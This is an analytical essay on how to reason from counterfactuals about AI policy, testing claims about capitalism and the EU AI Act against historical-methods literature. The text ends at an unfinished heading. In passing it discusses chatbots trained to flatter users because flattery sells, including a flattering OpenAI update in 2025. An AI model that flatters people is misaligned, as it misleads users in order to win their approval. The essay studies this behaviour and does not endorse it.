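# How to draw defensible conclusions about AI safety institutions from a single history

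## Why one history makes causes hard to learn

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past condition had been different. Historians rely on counterfactuals when they argue about the causes of wars, and economists when they estimate how much a railway added to national income. Artificial intelligence has developed only once, so people also rely on counterfactuals when they argue about whether other laws or another economic system would have slowed its development or made it safer.

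One common argument is that capitalism made AI development reckless. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), the sociologist Nick Couldry starts with the resignations of two people, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, who thought their employers were ignoring risks to human survival. He then turns to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that the company was losing its ability to check its models by reading their reasoning. Pachocki nonetheless proposed only to pace the work on self-improving AI, because a company needs such AI to stay at the frontier. "The disease is capitalism", Couldry concludes. Sanders and Schneier (2026) make a milder claim in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, that gaps in outdated political and economic systems are the primary influence on how people develop and use AI. In *The trillion-dollar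 AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported a related view among insiders, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

The other argument is that European regulation, usually the European Union's general law on AI systems, the AI Act, holds AI back. In an interview covered by Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025), Roland Busch, the head of the German engineering company Siemens, said, "The AI Act is one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind". He has since repeated the criticism, saying that Europe needs perhaps two years to pass such a law, in which time AI models may have advanced six or eight times, according to Trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). In a speech carried by Daily Maverick (2026), the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to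 free industrial AI from what he called a regulatory straitjacket.

Much of what these people describe can be observed. AI companies did race one another, and Europe did pass the AI Act. But each argument also depends on a claim about a history that nobody observed, in which AI developed under another economic system or Europe never passed the law. Siemens's spending shows that even evidence that looks direct can leave such a claim unsettled. DIGIT reported that most of the company's planned €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States, and that Busch blamed the AI Act and the Data Act, a second European law. Busch is well placed to explain the plan, but his explanation doesn't establish that the money would have stayed in Europe without the AI Act. Europe would still have had the Data Act. It would also have had fragmented energy networks, which Fortune (2026) discussed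 alongside regulation in its account of criticisms of the European economy by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. And as a chief executive who wants lighter rules, Busch has a reason to stress the one obstacle that legislators can remove.

### The missing outcome

Statisticians define the effect of a cause in a given case as the difference between two potential outcomes, the result with the cause and the result without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so the difference can't be observed directly.

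| Version of history | Pace of AI development in Europe | Safety of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cause present | With the AI Act: observed | Under capitalism: observed |
| Cause absent | Without the AI Act: missing | Under another economic system: missing |

The effect of a cause is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the cause and Y(0) is the outcome without it, which is unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of European AI activity stands at 40 today. That value is equally compatible with three different effects of the AI Act. The law lowered the index by 20 points if it would otherwise have stood at 60, made no difference if it would have stood at 40 anyway, and raised it by 10 points if it would have stood at 30, perhaps because customers trust regulated products more.

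More research on Europe under the AI Act can't fill in the missing row of the table. A better count of European start-ups would make the 40 more accurate, and another five years of data would show where the index goes next, but both describe Europe with the Act, so they belong in the top row. Data from before the law can't simply be put in the missing row either. Europe had no AI Act in 2023, but it also had weaker models to work with and faced much smaller American spending. Anyone who uses 2023 as a stand-in for the missing row has to assume that these other changes would have left the index where it was, or estimate their effect and correct for it.

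Evidence from inside the case can still help. If a firm's memo cancels a European product and gives the AI Act as the reason, some guesses about what would have happened without the Act become more credible than others. But these guesses rest on both the memo and an argument about what the firm would otherwise have done.

Having many cases does not remove the problem. Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that a researcher can observe one unit with a treatment and another without it, but never the same unit both ways under identical conditions. Medical researchers work around this by assigning patients to the drug at random and comparing group averages, though they still can't learn how a particular patient who took the drug would have done without it. Nobody can use this method to study how economic systems affect whole planets, because the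 systems can't be assigned at random.

James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) explains the same difficulty in terms of degrees of freedom: the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes under study, minus one. With one history and one suspected cause, that gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative figure means that the data cannot determine the size of the effect, much as a single point on a graph cannot determine the slope of a line. Each additional suspected cause lowers the figure by one, so if an analyst thinks that capitalism, rivalry between states and cheap computing power all contributed to reckless AI development, it drops to −3. Fearon concludes that anyone who wants to make a causal claim must find more cases, either real or imagined. He also rejects the idea that historians and others who study few cases have a special method that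 exempts them from this, because the same statistical principles apply however few the cases are.

### What follows if the cause is removed

How much a causal claim implies about the missing row depends on the kind of cause involved. People rarely specify the kind, and the two claims about AI involve different ones.

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. If capitalism was necessary for reckless AI development, then under any other system people would have developed AI with reasonable care. That is a very strong claim, and it fails if even one realistic alternative, such as a secretive state programme in an arms race, would also have been reckless.

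A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome whenever it is present, but the outcome might still occur without it, because something else might produce the same result. Levy observes that the most we can infer from the cause's absence is that one path to the outcome has closed, which presumably makes the outcome less likely. An example that Fearon discusses shows how small the change can be. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the great powers would have avoided war after 1945 even without nuclear weapons, because the memory of the Second World War and the fear of another conventional war already deterred them. If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons could have been sufficient to keep the peace, yet their absence would have changed little.

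Couldry writes of the "inevitability" of a conflict with human life when people develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost exclusively for economic ends. He is claiming that such development is sufficient to cause the conflict. Even if he is right, a different economic system might not have done any better. One of the economic ends he lists is national competition, a motive that a state-owned AI industry could easily share. Readers who conclude that socialism would have produced safer AI have added a premise of their own, the one that most needs defending.

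Most causes in social life are weaker than either of these and only raise the probability of an outcome. Without such a cause, the outcome would be less likely or smaller, but might well still occur. Busch's phrase "one of the key reasons" seems to describe this kind of cause. It implies that Europe would probably be less far behind without the AI Act, which is consistent with Europe still trailing the United States. Such claims are easier to believe but harder to refute, because no single course of events contradicts them.

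An outcome may depend on a condition that few people would call its cause, a complication Fearon calls the problem of Cleopatra's nose. Pascal suggested that if her nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and the history of the West might have gone differently. If so, the First World War, or at least the one that took place, would not have happened without that nose, yet hardly anyone would call the nose a cause of the war. Similarly, without decades of demand for video games, cheap graphics processors might not have been available when researchers needed them to train neural networks, but it would be odd to say that gamers made AI development reckless. Fearon suggests asking whether the condition made this outcome any more probable than the countless others that could have followed it. Even with Cleopatra's nose as it was, a world war in 1914 was almost infinitely unlikely.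 By contrast, the belief among European leaders in 1914 that whoever attacked first would win made war in particular more likely.

Ranking causes is harder still. Fearon argues that to show one cause mattered more than another, one needs at least two imagined histories, each keeping one cause and removing the other. Sanders and Schneier's claim that gaps in political and economic systems are the *primary* influence on AI therefore requires some reason to think that AI development would have gone worse with the gaps but no military rivalry, for example, than with the rivalry but no gaps.

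### The dispute over counterfactuals in history

Many historians would object that counterfactual reasoning has no place in their subject. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom Levy quotes, wrote in 1933 that counterfactual history was "not merely bad or doubtful history, but the complete rejection of history". The historian E. H. Carr considered it a parlour game, and E. P. Thompson, a Marxist historian, dismissed counterfactual fictions as unhistorical in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978).

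The scorn has a reasonable complaint behind it, which Levy breaks into three parts: the choice of turning point is arbitrary, the account of what came next is speculation, and the result tends to be self-serving. Both claims about AI are open to the last charge. Siemens would gain from lighter regulation, and *Jacobin* is a socialist magazine. In each case the unobserved history supports a conclusion its author already favoured. That does not make either claim false, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the author's confidence.

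Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, devoted his book *Altered Pasts* (2013) to this complaint. He regards most counterfactual history as wishful thinking and describes it as more or less a monopoly of the political right, because it exaggerates what individual leaders can do and neglects large social forces. He also objects to its method, saying that historians prefer to add causes until an event is overdetermined, meaning that if one cause had failed, the others would still have brought it about.

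The political part of this argument applies poorly to AI, where the left has a sweeping counterfactual of its own. The methodological part undermines itself, because the claim that an event would still have occurred if one of its causes had failed is itself counterfactual. It says that changing the antecedent (the past condition) would have left the outcome the same. Serious counterfactual studies often reach this sort of conclusion. Levy cites Frank Harvey, who argues in his work on the Iraq War that the United States would probably have invaded even if Al Gore had won the 2000 presidential election. So the method does not automatically favour great leaders over social forces.

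Niall Ferguson, who edited a well-known collection of counterfactual essays, makes a similar argument against Evans in Elman, Ferguson and Mueller's *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (2017). Ferguson is a party to the dispute, and his tone shows it, but his quotations from Evans's own history of Nazi Germany are awkward for Evans. Evans writes there that things might have gone differently "at almost every turn", and that Hitler's death in July 1944 might have shortened the war by some months and saved millions of lives. Evans apparently could not explain the period without the counterfactual reasoning he rejects.

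Max Weber gave the general reason in 1905, in reply to the historian Eduard Meyer, who considered it idle to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war in 1866. Weber argued that the question bears on how much the decision mattered among the other factors. Anyone who says that Bismarck's decision brought about the war already has a view on what would have happened without it. Fearon extends the argument to social science in general, since explaining why an event occurred means explaining why it occurred *rather than* some alternative that did not happen. A writer can avoid counterfactuals by recording only that Europe passed the AI Act and that Siemens then chose to invest in America. Saying that Siemens did so because of the Act implies a claim about what it would have done without the Act, even if the writer never states that claim.

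This reply seems correct, but it shows only that causal claims contain counterfactuals, not that anyone can know which counterfactuals are true. Fearon himself declines to give a firm verdict on how reliable counterfactual arguments are. Carr's worries about arbitrariness and self-interest are therefore still reasons to use counterfactuals with discipline, and they are part of why Levy and others have drawn up criteria for telling better counterfactuals from worse ones.

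### Imagined cases and real ones

If a causal claim needs a second case, Fearon sees only two ways to get one. The analyst can imagine the same case without the cause and reason about what would have followed. The analyst can also look for real cases that lack the cause but resemble the first in the other respects that matter, and see whether the outcome differs.

Fearon illustrates both methods with the theory that a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief that striking first brought great military advantages, helped to cause the First World War. A researcher could test the theory on real cases by collecting many international disputes, some of which ended in war, and checking whether war was more common when leaders believed more strongly in attacking first, after allowing for other influences. Stephen Van Evera, a proponent of the theory, instead imagined the Europe of 1914 with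 leaders who understood how strong the defence really was. He argued that they would have felt less pressure to mobilise early, and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would in all likelihood have remained minor.

Van Evera's argument depends on the general principle that leaders respond rationally to what they believe, which must be supported by evidence from outside this case. It also assumes that the rest of 1914 would have stayed much the same without the belief. Scott Sagan disputed this second assumption. He replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and that this weakness might have led to other wars.

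Comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual assumption, even though every case actually happened. In Fearon's formulation, the assumption is that if the cases had taken different values of the cause, the other influences on the outcome would not have been systematically different. Random assignment secures this in an experiment, apart from chance variation, but researchers comparing historical cases have to argue for it. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act and has more advanced AI companies than Europe, but it also has deeper capital markets and had a head start in the industry. Anyone who simply compared the two would attribute the effects of these advantages to the absence of regulation. Techniques such as synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the affected place from a weighted average of unaffected ones, can reduce the error but still depend on the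 assumption.

With a large sample of real cases, a researcher can also calculate how easily chance alone might have produced the pattern. A researcher can't do this for an imagined case, so its credibility depends entirely on how plausible the argument is. A plausible argument is sometimes enough. As Fearon notes, nobody needs a survey to conclude that a bullet through the heart killed the victim. But for most claims about AI policy, plausible arguments point in several directions, which is a good reason to use real comparisons wherever they exist.

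Comparison cases exist for regulation, since different jurisdictions have adopted different rules. There is no direct comparison for capitalism, because no fully planned economy has built a frontier AI model. Fearon describes the same problem for scholars who ask whether nuclear weapons kept the peace after 1945. The world had no earlier experience of such weapons, so these scholars had to argue about what the post-war world would have been like without them.

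## Stating a claim that evidence can bear on

Nobody can choose good comparison cases, real or imagined, for a vague claim. Levy wants anyone who makes a counterfactual claim to specify the antecedent, the outcome, the causal path between them, and whether the antecedent would have guaranteed the outcome or only made it more probable. Claims about AI also need a place and a period, since rules differ between jurisdictions and the technology changes a great deal within a year. Finally, a claim should include how much confidence the evidence allows.

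Levy's example of vagueness is the common belief that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. "Without the assassination" could mean that the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, Sophie, or that nobody tried to kill the archduke. Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. "No war" could mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it could apply to that summer or to the next several years.

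"Europe without the AI Act" has the same problem. It could mean that the European Commission never proposed the law in 2021, or that the European Parliament voted it down in 2024. In the first history, companies never prepare for the law, while in the second they have had three years to prepare and some may already have moved projects abroad. Busch's complaint about the Act could be right about one history and wrong about the other.

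### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "capitalism made AI unsafe" leaves nearly everything open. "Capitalism" could refer to private investment, competition between companies, dependence on paying customers or ownership by shareholders, and "unsafe" is at least as broad. Someone who uses the sentence might mean any of these:

1. If private investors had not financed AI companies since 2020, the best model in the world at the end of 2026 would have been less capable, because developers would have bought fewer chips.
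2. If the leading American AI companies had not competed for customers, they would have kept their pledges to pause dangerous development until at least June 2026, because none of them would have feared losing its position.
3. If American chatbot companies had not depended on pleasing their users, their 2025 models would have flattered people less, because developers would have had less reason to train for approval.
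4. If a public agency had owned the leading American laboratories, they would have spent a larger share of their 2025 research budgets on safety, because managers would not have owed shareholders a return.

Any one of these claims could be true while the other three are false. Private investors may have paid for chips that no government would have bought, even if competition had nothing to do with the broken pledges. Competition may have caused the broken pledges even if governments would have bought just as many chips. Chatbots may flatter people because flattery sells, even if a public owner would have spent no more on safety. And a public owner might have spent more on safety and still produced flattering chatbots, since the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, whoever employs them.

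The first claim is about safety only if one adds that more capable models are more dangerous. The third falls on both sides of the distinction that Sanders and Schneier draw between technology problems and capitalism problems. They class flattery as a technology problem and the fair sharing of AI's energy costs as a capitalism problem. Yet they explain the flattery by saying that developers choose to train models that please users, which sounds like a market incentive. Whether flattery is a technology problem or a capitalism problem depends on what developers would have done without that incentive, so the classification is itself a counterfactual claim.

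### How much detail to include

If someone says only that AI would have been different without capitalism, no evidence could count against them, because any difference would prove them right. To guard against this problem in its own reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2005), the UN body that assesses climate research, warned its authors not to trivialise statements just to increase confidence in them, and asked for explicit time frames and carefully defined outcomes.

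A claim can also be too detailed, because each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Suppose someone claims that without the AI Act, Siemens would have kept its planned investment in Europe, spent most of it in Germany, produced an industrial model by the end of 2026, outsold every American rival and drawn other companies back to the continent. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it is probably false even though each step is probable. Levy points out that detail in the antecedent has a similar effect, because a very specific alternative past was less likely to occur. He recommends moderate specificity.

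That advice is rather vague, but the Franz Ferdinand case suggests applying it by keeping the details that would change the answer. For the first of the four claims, the answer depends heavily on whether governments would have replaced the missing investors and hardly at all on which ministry would have paid.

### Slower versus safer

Speed is how quickly AI becomes more capable, and safety is how little harm it does or threatens to do. Delay can make AI more or less safe, but people often treat evidence about speed as evidence about safety, and so assume that a law which delays AI also makes it safer.

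Slowing AI development can reduce risk by giving safety work time to catch up. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, publicly agreed to slow development of the most advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace, according to a news summary in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated record of AI problems reported in the media. A slowdown only helps if people use the extra time for safety work, and if that work doesn't need the more capable models being delayed.

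Delay can also raise risk by leading to a sudden jump later. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how this might happen, though it is about company strategy, not regulation. It observed that companies were still building data centres quickly while their training runs grew slowly, so growth in training runs "could come back with a vengeance". A law that capped training runs but left companies free to buy chips might have the same effect.

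The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, training runs would be 5 times their current size after one year and 25 times after two. If a cap held runs at their current size for two years, a company might jump straight to the 25-fold run on the day the cap ended, and nobody would have had a year to find the faults in the intermediate model. The jump could well be smaller, because developers need time and experiments to make new training methods work at a larger scale, which is part of Epoch AI's explanation for the modest size of GPT-5. Still, showing that a cap limited training runs isn't enough to show that it improved safety.

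Some changes might also make AI safer without slowing it. Sanders and Schneier, who reject slowing AI's improvement as a goal, want reforms of this kind. They would steer AI towards public benefit through taxes, antitrust enforcement and requirements that companies pay for their environmental costs.

### Measuring speed

Capability scores come closest to what most people mean by speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Among earlier kinds of model, the best score had risen by 6 points a year.

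AI progress has not clearly accelerated in every area. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found clear acceleration in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

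One of the three comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the measure as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mainly in software, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. The test no longer measures strong models precisely. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

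The measures also give different dates for the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024. An event in the summer of 2024 could therefore have caused the acceleration in METR's measure, but it came too late to have caused the one in Epoch AI's index. An analyst should choose the measure before looking at the results and record its version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 on Epoch AI's index in the earlier analysis and 153.06 in the September data, and Epoch AI changed the method again in November 2026.

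Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an attractive measure because it is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. But companies seldom publish these figures, and more compute does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Compute for the final training run also excludes experiments. OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so its total effort was probably increasing while its training run shrank.

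Release dates are the easiest measure to collect and probably the worst. In Epoch AI's data, more than eleven months passed between the release of GPT-4, in March 2023, and the next model to beat its score. In the first half of 2026, new records came four to seven weeks apart. Claude Fable 5 then set a record on 9 June, and none of the twenty models in the data released between then and mid-August beat it. That summer looks busy if we count releases but stalled if we count records. Neither count includes models that companies were using internally and had not yet released.

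### Measuring safety

Safety is harder to measure, partly because the worst outcomes people fear have not happened and may never produce a series of data. There is yearly data on smaller harms. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review reports of AI causing or nearly causing harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If people's use of AI grew by more than 55% over the same year, recorded incidents per use fell, and the same figures could support a claim that AI became safer.

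Incident counts also depend on who is counting. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, because it collects news automatically in many languages. The OECD notes that incidents have still fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor lists both actual harm and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it includes a naval battle between drones and a chief executive's warning about future AI. The AI Incident Database (2026) says it covers only a fraction of reality. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* cautions that the database's editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so an apparent trend may change later.

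Evaluations test a model directly, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Stanford HAI reported that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on a safety test called AILuminate in normal use, but every model did worse when people deliberately tried to get round its safeguards. Whether these results show that a model is "safe" depends on whether the claim is about normal use or about such attempts. Coverage is also poor, because nearly all leading developers publish capability results but few publish results on safety and related tests.

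Spending is hard to use as a test of the fourth claim about capitalism. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't separate safety research from everything else, and separating it would be difficult even with the company's accounts. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Spending is also only an input, and some of the money spent on safety will achieve nothing.

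The last measure, whether companies keep to their stated policies, bears most directly on the second claim. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger points, with some citing what their competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

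But a company can avoid breaking promises by making none, or by adopting a weak policy that is easy to follow. Breaking a pledge to pause may also do no harm if the dangerous situation never arises. The index grades cover more than adherence, but they too describe company practices. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that such scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

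### Europe or the world

"AI in Europe" can mean the models that European companies build, the models that people in Europe use, or the research that takes place there. By the first meaning, Europe is well behind. In April 2026 the French company Mistral released a model that scored 142.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, when the best score in the world was 161.7. Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI had reached Mistral's level sixteen months earlier. By the second meaning, the gap is smaller, because people in Europe can subscribe to American models. The third meaning is harder to apply. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, but an American company owns it, and the United Kingdom is in Europe but outside the EU and its AI Act.

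The choice affects conclusions about safety as much as speed. The Future of Life Institute saw a mismatch between the EU's lead in AI safety regulation and the last-place ranking of Mistral, its top AI company, in the index. That ranking would damage a claim that EU law makes European companies careful. It is much weaker evidence about whether EU law protects people in Europe, because most of them may be using models from companies with better grades.

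"AI in the world" is a different unit again, because a rule can move development without reducing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies employ 100 researchers on a certain kind of model in Europe and 900 elsewhere. A European law drives away 30 of the European jobs, and companies recreate 28 of them in the United States. Development has then fallen by 30% in Europe and by 0.2% worldwide. If the American rules are looser, those 28 researchers may also be working less safely than before, so the law could make AI development safer in Europe but slightly more dangerous overall. Similarly, if the AI Act caused Siemens's plan to put most of its industrial AI investment into the United States, the plan would be a loss for Europe but perhaps not for the world.

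A rule can also change what developers build. The American government has tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China, and Sanders and Schneier describe Chinese developers producing smaller, more efficient models that run on commodity hardware, and giving them away. They do not show that the restrictions caused this, and they mention that the Chinese government had its own reasons to encourage it. If the restrictions did contribute, the American policy would look like a success when judged by the size of China's largest training runs, but might look like a failure when judged by how widely people use Chinese models. Comparisons between places have to allow for the effects of one place's rules on another, called spillovers.

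### How strong the claim is

The remaining part of a claim is its strength. The IPCC's guidance lists how much can be said about a finding, from cases where even the direction of a change is unclear, through a known direction, an order of magnitude and a range, up to a full probability distribution. Evidence from one history will rarely support a claim at the upper end. A shorter scale is enough for claims about AI institutions. Its examples only illustrate the wording.

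| Strength | What the evidence supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A believable mechanism, but no good reason to favour this effect over the opposite or none | Without the AI Act, European companies might have built more capable models by the end of 2026 |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50%, with the opposite or no effect still a serious possibility | They would probably have built more capable models |
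| Direction known | Strong reasons to expect this effect and not the opposite, but little idea of its size | They would have built more capable models, by an unknown margin |
| Size estimated | A range, or at least a figure correct to within a factor of ten, and the assumptions behind it | Their best model would have scored 2 to 6 points higher on the Epoch index |

The second step takes the term "more likely than not" from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which uses it for any probability above 50%. The note also warns against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Similarly, "possible" means that nobody has enough evidence to give a useful figure, not that the chance is 50%.

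The strength of the evidence for a claim doesn't depend on the kind of cause involved. An analyst could have excellent evidence that the AI Act slightly raised the chance of companies leaving Europe, or very poor evidence that it forced them to leave. The strength of the evidence also doesn't depend on how likely the alternative past was. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing causes and effects independently where one finding depends on another. The European Parliament may have had little chance of rejecting the AI Act in 2024, but an analyst could still have good evidence about what a rejection would have led to.

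The strength of the conclusion that evidence supports can differ between versions of a claim. Good records of projects that companies cancelled because of the AI Act could establish the direction of the Act's effect on AI development in Europe. On their own, those records might show only that the Act may have affected how quickly AI advances worldwide, and they wouldn't show whether it made anyone safer.

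## Choosing an alternative past and tracing what follows

After stating a claim's antecedent, an analyst still has to decide how it could have come about and work out what would have followed. In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published rules for doing this, which Levy later revised and extended. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Lebow proposed a similar list, which he expected to weed out poor counterfactuals but not to prove good ones right.

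### Changing as little as possible

All three lists ask for clarity, and Lebow wants the conditions an antecedent would have needed to be as clear as its wording. For example, some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death. Fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and then to impose harsh limits on travel and trade over merchants' objections. Spelling out these conditions makes the antecedent look much less realistic.

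The minimal-rewrite rule is that an alternative past should change as little of the real past as possible. If the imagined past differs from the real one in ten ways, nobody can tell which difference changed the outcome. Researchers who compare real cases look for closely matched ones for the same reason. An Al Gore victory in the 2000 presidential election is a good alternative because a few hundred more votes in Florida would have produced it. A failed attack on Franz Ferdinand is another. One of Gavrilo Princip's accomplices had already missed the archduke that day, and the archduke's car stopped in front of Princip only because the procession had taken a wrong turn. Levy thinks the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed, which makes this alternative even better. In AI policy, a comparably small change would be California's governor signing the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 instead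 of vetoing it.

The rule restricts only the antecedent. The purpose of the exercise is to find out how large or small the antecedent's consequences would be.

Nobody can follow the rule exactly, because one change always brings others. President Gore would have appointed a different defence secretary. Podestà and Madia (2025), in *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method*, describe a looser version, taken from the methodologist Runhardt. The analyst must hold constant only those influences on the outcome that don't run through the cause. Gore's defence secretary may differ from Bush's, because presidents affect decisions about war partly by choosing their advisers, but Saddam Hussein's conduct before the election must stay the same.

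The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much history one has rewritten. Lebow points out that several small, realistic changes can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one, especially if they lead more directly to the outcome.

### Options that people considered and options they missed

Historians disagree about whether an alternative past may include choices that nobody at the time thought of. Niall Ferguson would accept only alternatives that written evidence shows contemporaries considered. His rule stops historians from crediting the leaders of 1914 with ideas that became common only later, and it gives critics a document to check. The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen are stricter, accepting only policy options that were available, considered and narrowly defeated.

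Lebow calls Ferguson's rule a straitjacket. It favours elites who kept records and felt safe enough to write down their thoughts. It also excludes accidents, illness, bad weather and impulsive acts, which supply many of the best small changes. For example, it rules out changing the wrong turn that the archduke's driver took in Sarajevo, because nobody deliberated over it beforehand. Lebow also says that Ferguson breaks the rule himself. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson argues that a larger German army might have averted the First World War, but the chancellor never seriously considered the enlargement, and Ferguson describes the spending as politically impossible.

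The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder wanted historians to ask what else leaders could have done under the existing circumstances, including options they failed to see or take seriously. Historians can then treat the failure to see an option as a cause, which Ferguson's rule makes difficult. If no government in a crisis thinks of a workable compromise and war follows, that failure is part of the explanation. The danger is that a historian with a century of hindsight can always find an option that leaders missed.

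Levy approaches the dispute by asking why people neglected the option. If a message got lost in a system that normally worked, or an erratic leader ignored a proposal for no clear reason, the analyst can imagine the other choice without changing much else. If leaders passed over the option because they lacked the resources, expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits or feared a backlash at home, the analyst would have to change those circumstances too.

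This question seems more useful for AI than either historian's rule. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The proposal easily passes Ferguson's test, since it was in writing and thousands of people signed it. But the leading companies knew about the letter and kept training. If they kept training because they expected rivals to do the same, "the companies agree to pause" is a large change, because it requires a different competitive situation or different beliefs about it.

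### When the antecedent is an economic system

Levy warns that hypothetical changes in a country's political or economic system are much less likely to satisfy the minimal-rewrite rule. Such systems usually develop gradually, and whatever changed them would also have changed much else. His example is the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would not have entered a Cold War. Making the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have required so many earlier changes that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy itself.

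Podestà and Madia have the same doubt about the terrorist conflict in the Basque Country, which killed almost 800 people and subjected local businesses to extortion. The conflict was so entangled with the rest of Basque society that it is hard to imagine removing it without changing other things that affected the economy. They think single public policies are often better candidates, because a policy can be as limited an event as the election of one leader.

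By this standard, "without capitalism" is a very poor antecedent. A socialist United States, the extreme case, would presumably have had different universities, a different chip industry and different relations with China, so nobody knows enough about that country to predict how its AI laboratories would behave. Lebow would call this a miracle counterfactual, one with no realistic path from the actual past. He still thinks miracle counterfactuals can be useful. Epidemiologists assign unrealistic values to the infectiousness of a virus to learn how their models behave, and someone could similarly ask what a theory of profit-driven recklessness implies for a world without profits. The answer would clarify the theory but would not show what caused recklessness in the one history we have.

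The alternative is to identify which part of capitalism the claim is about, then look for a decision that could have gone differently and would have changed mainly that part. Each of the four meanings of "capitalism made AI unsafe" discussed earlier has at least one candidate decision.

| Part of capitalism | Smaller change |
|---|---|
| Private investment | In 2019 Microsoft declines to put $1 billion into OpenAI |
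| Competition | In 2022 OpenAI postpones ChatGPT, as Anthropic held back its own chatbot that year |
| Dependence on pleasing users | In April 2025 OpenAI trusts the testers who found a new version of its model slightly off, not the users who liked it, and cancels a flattering update |
| Ownership and control | In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board refuses to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive it has just dismissed |

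Each of these leaves the American economy, the supply of chips and the rivalry with China much as they were. Schroeder objected to this kind of substitution because, in his view, a major counterfactual changes too much to explain what happened and a minor one changes too little. Levy replies that small events sometimes have very large effects, and that we also learn something when a different leader or choice would have made no difference.

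Levy's reply works better for individual leaders than for economic systems. Suppose OpenAI's board had kept control and the race between AI companies had continued unchanged. A defender of capitalism could conclude that ownership doesn't matter much. A critic could answer, just as reasonably, that one nonprofit board could not have held out against a market full of competitors. Small changes can therefore test claims about parts of a system, but they can't show what would happen if all the parts changed together.

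### Tracing the consequences

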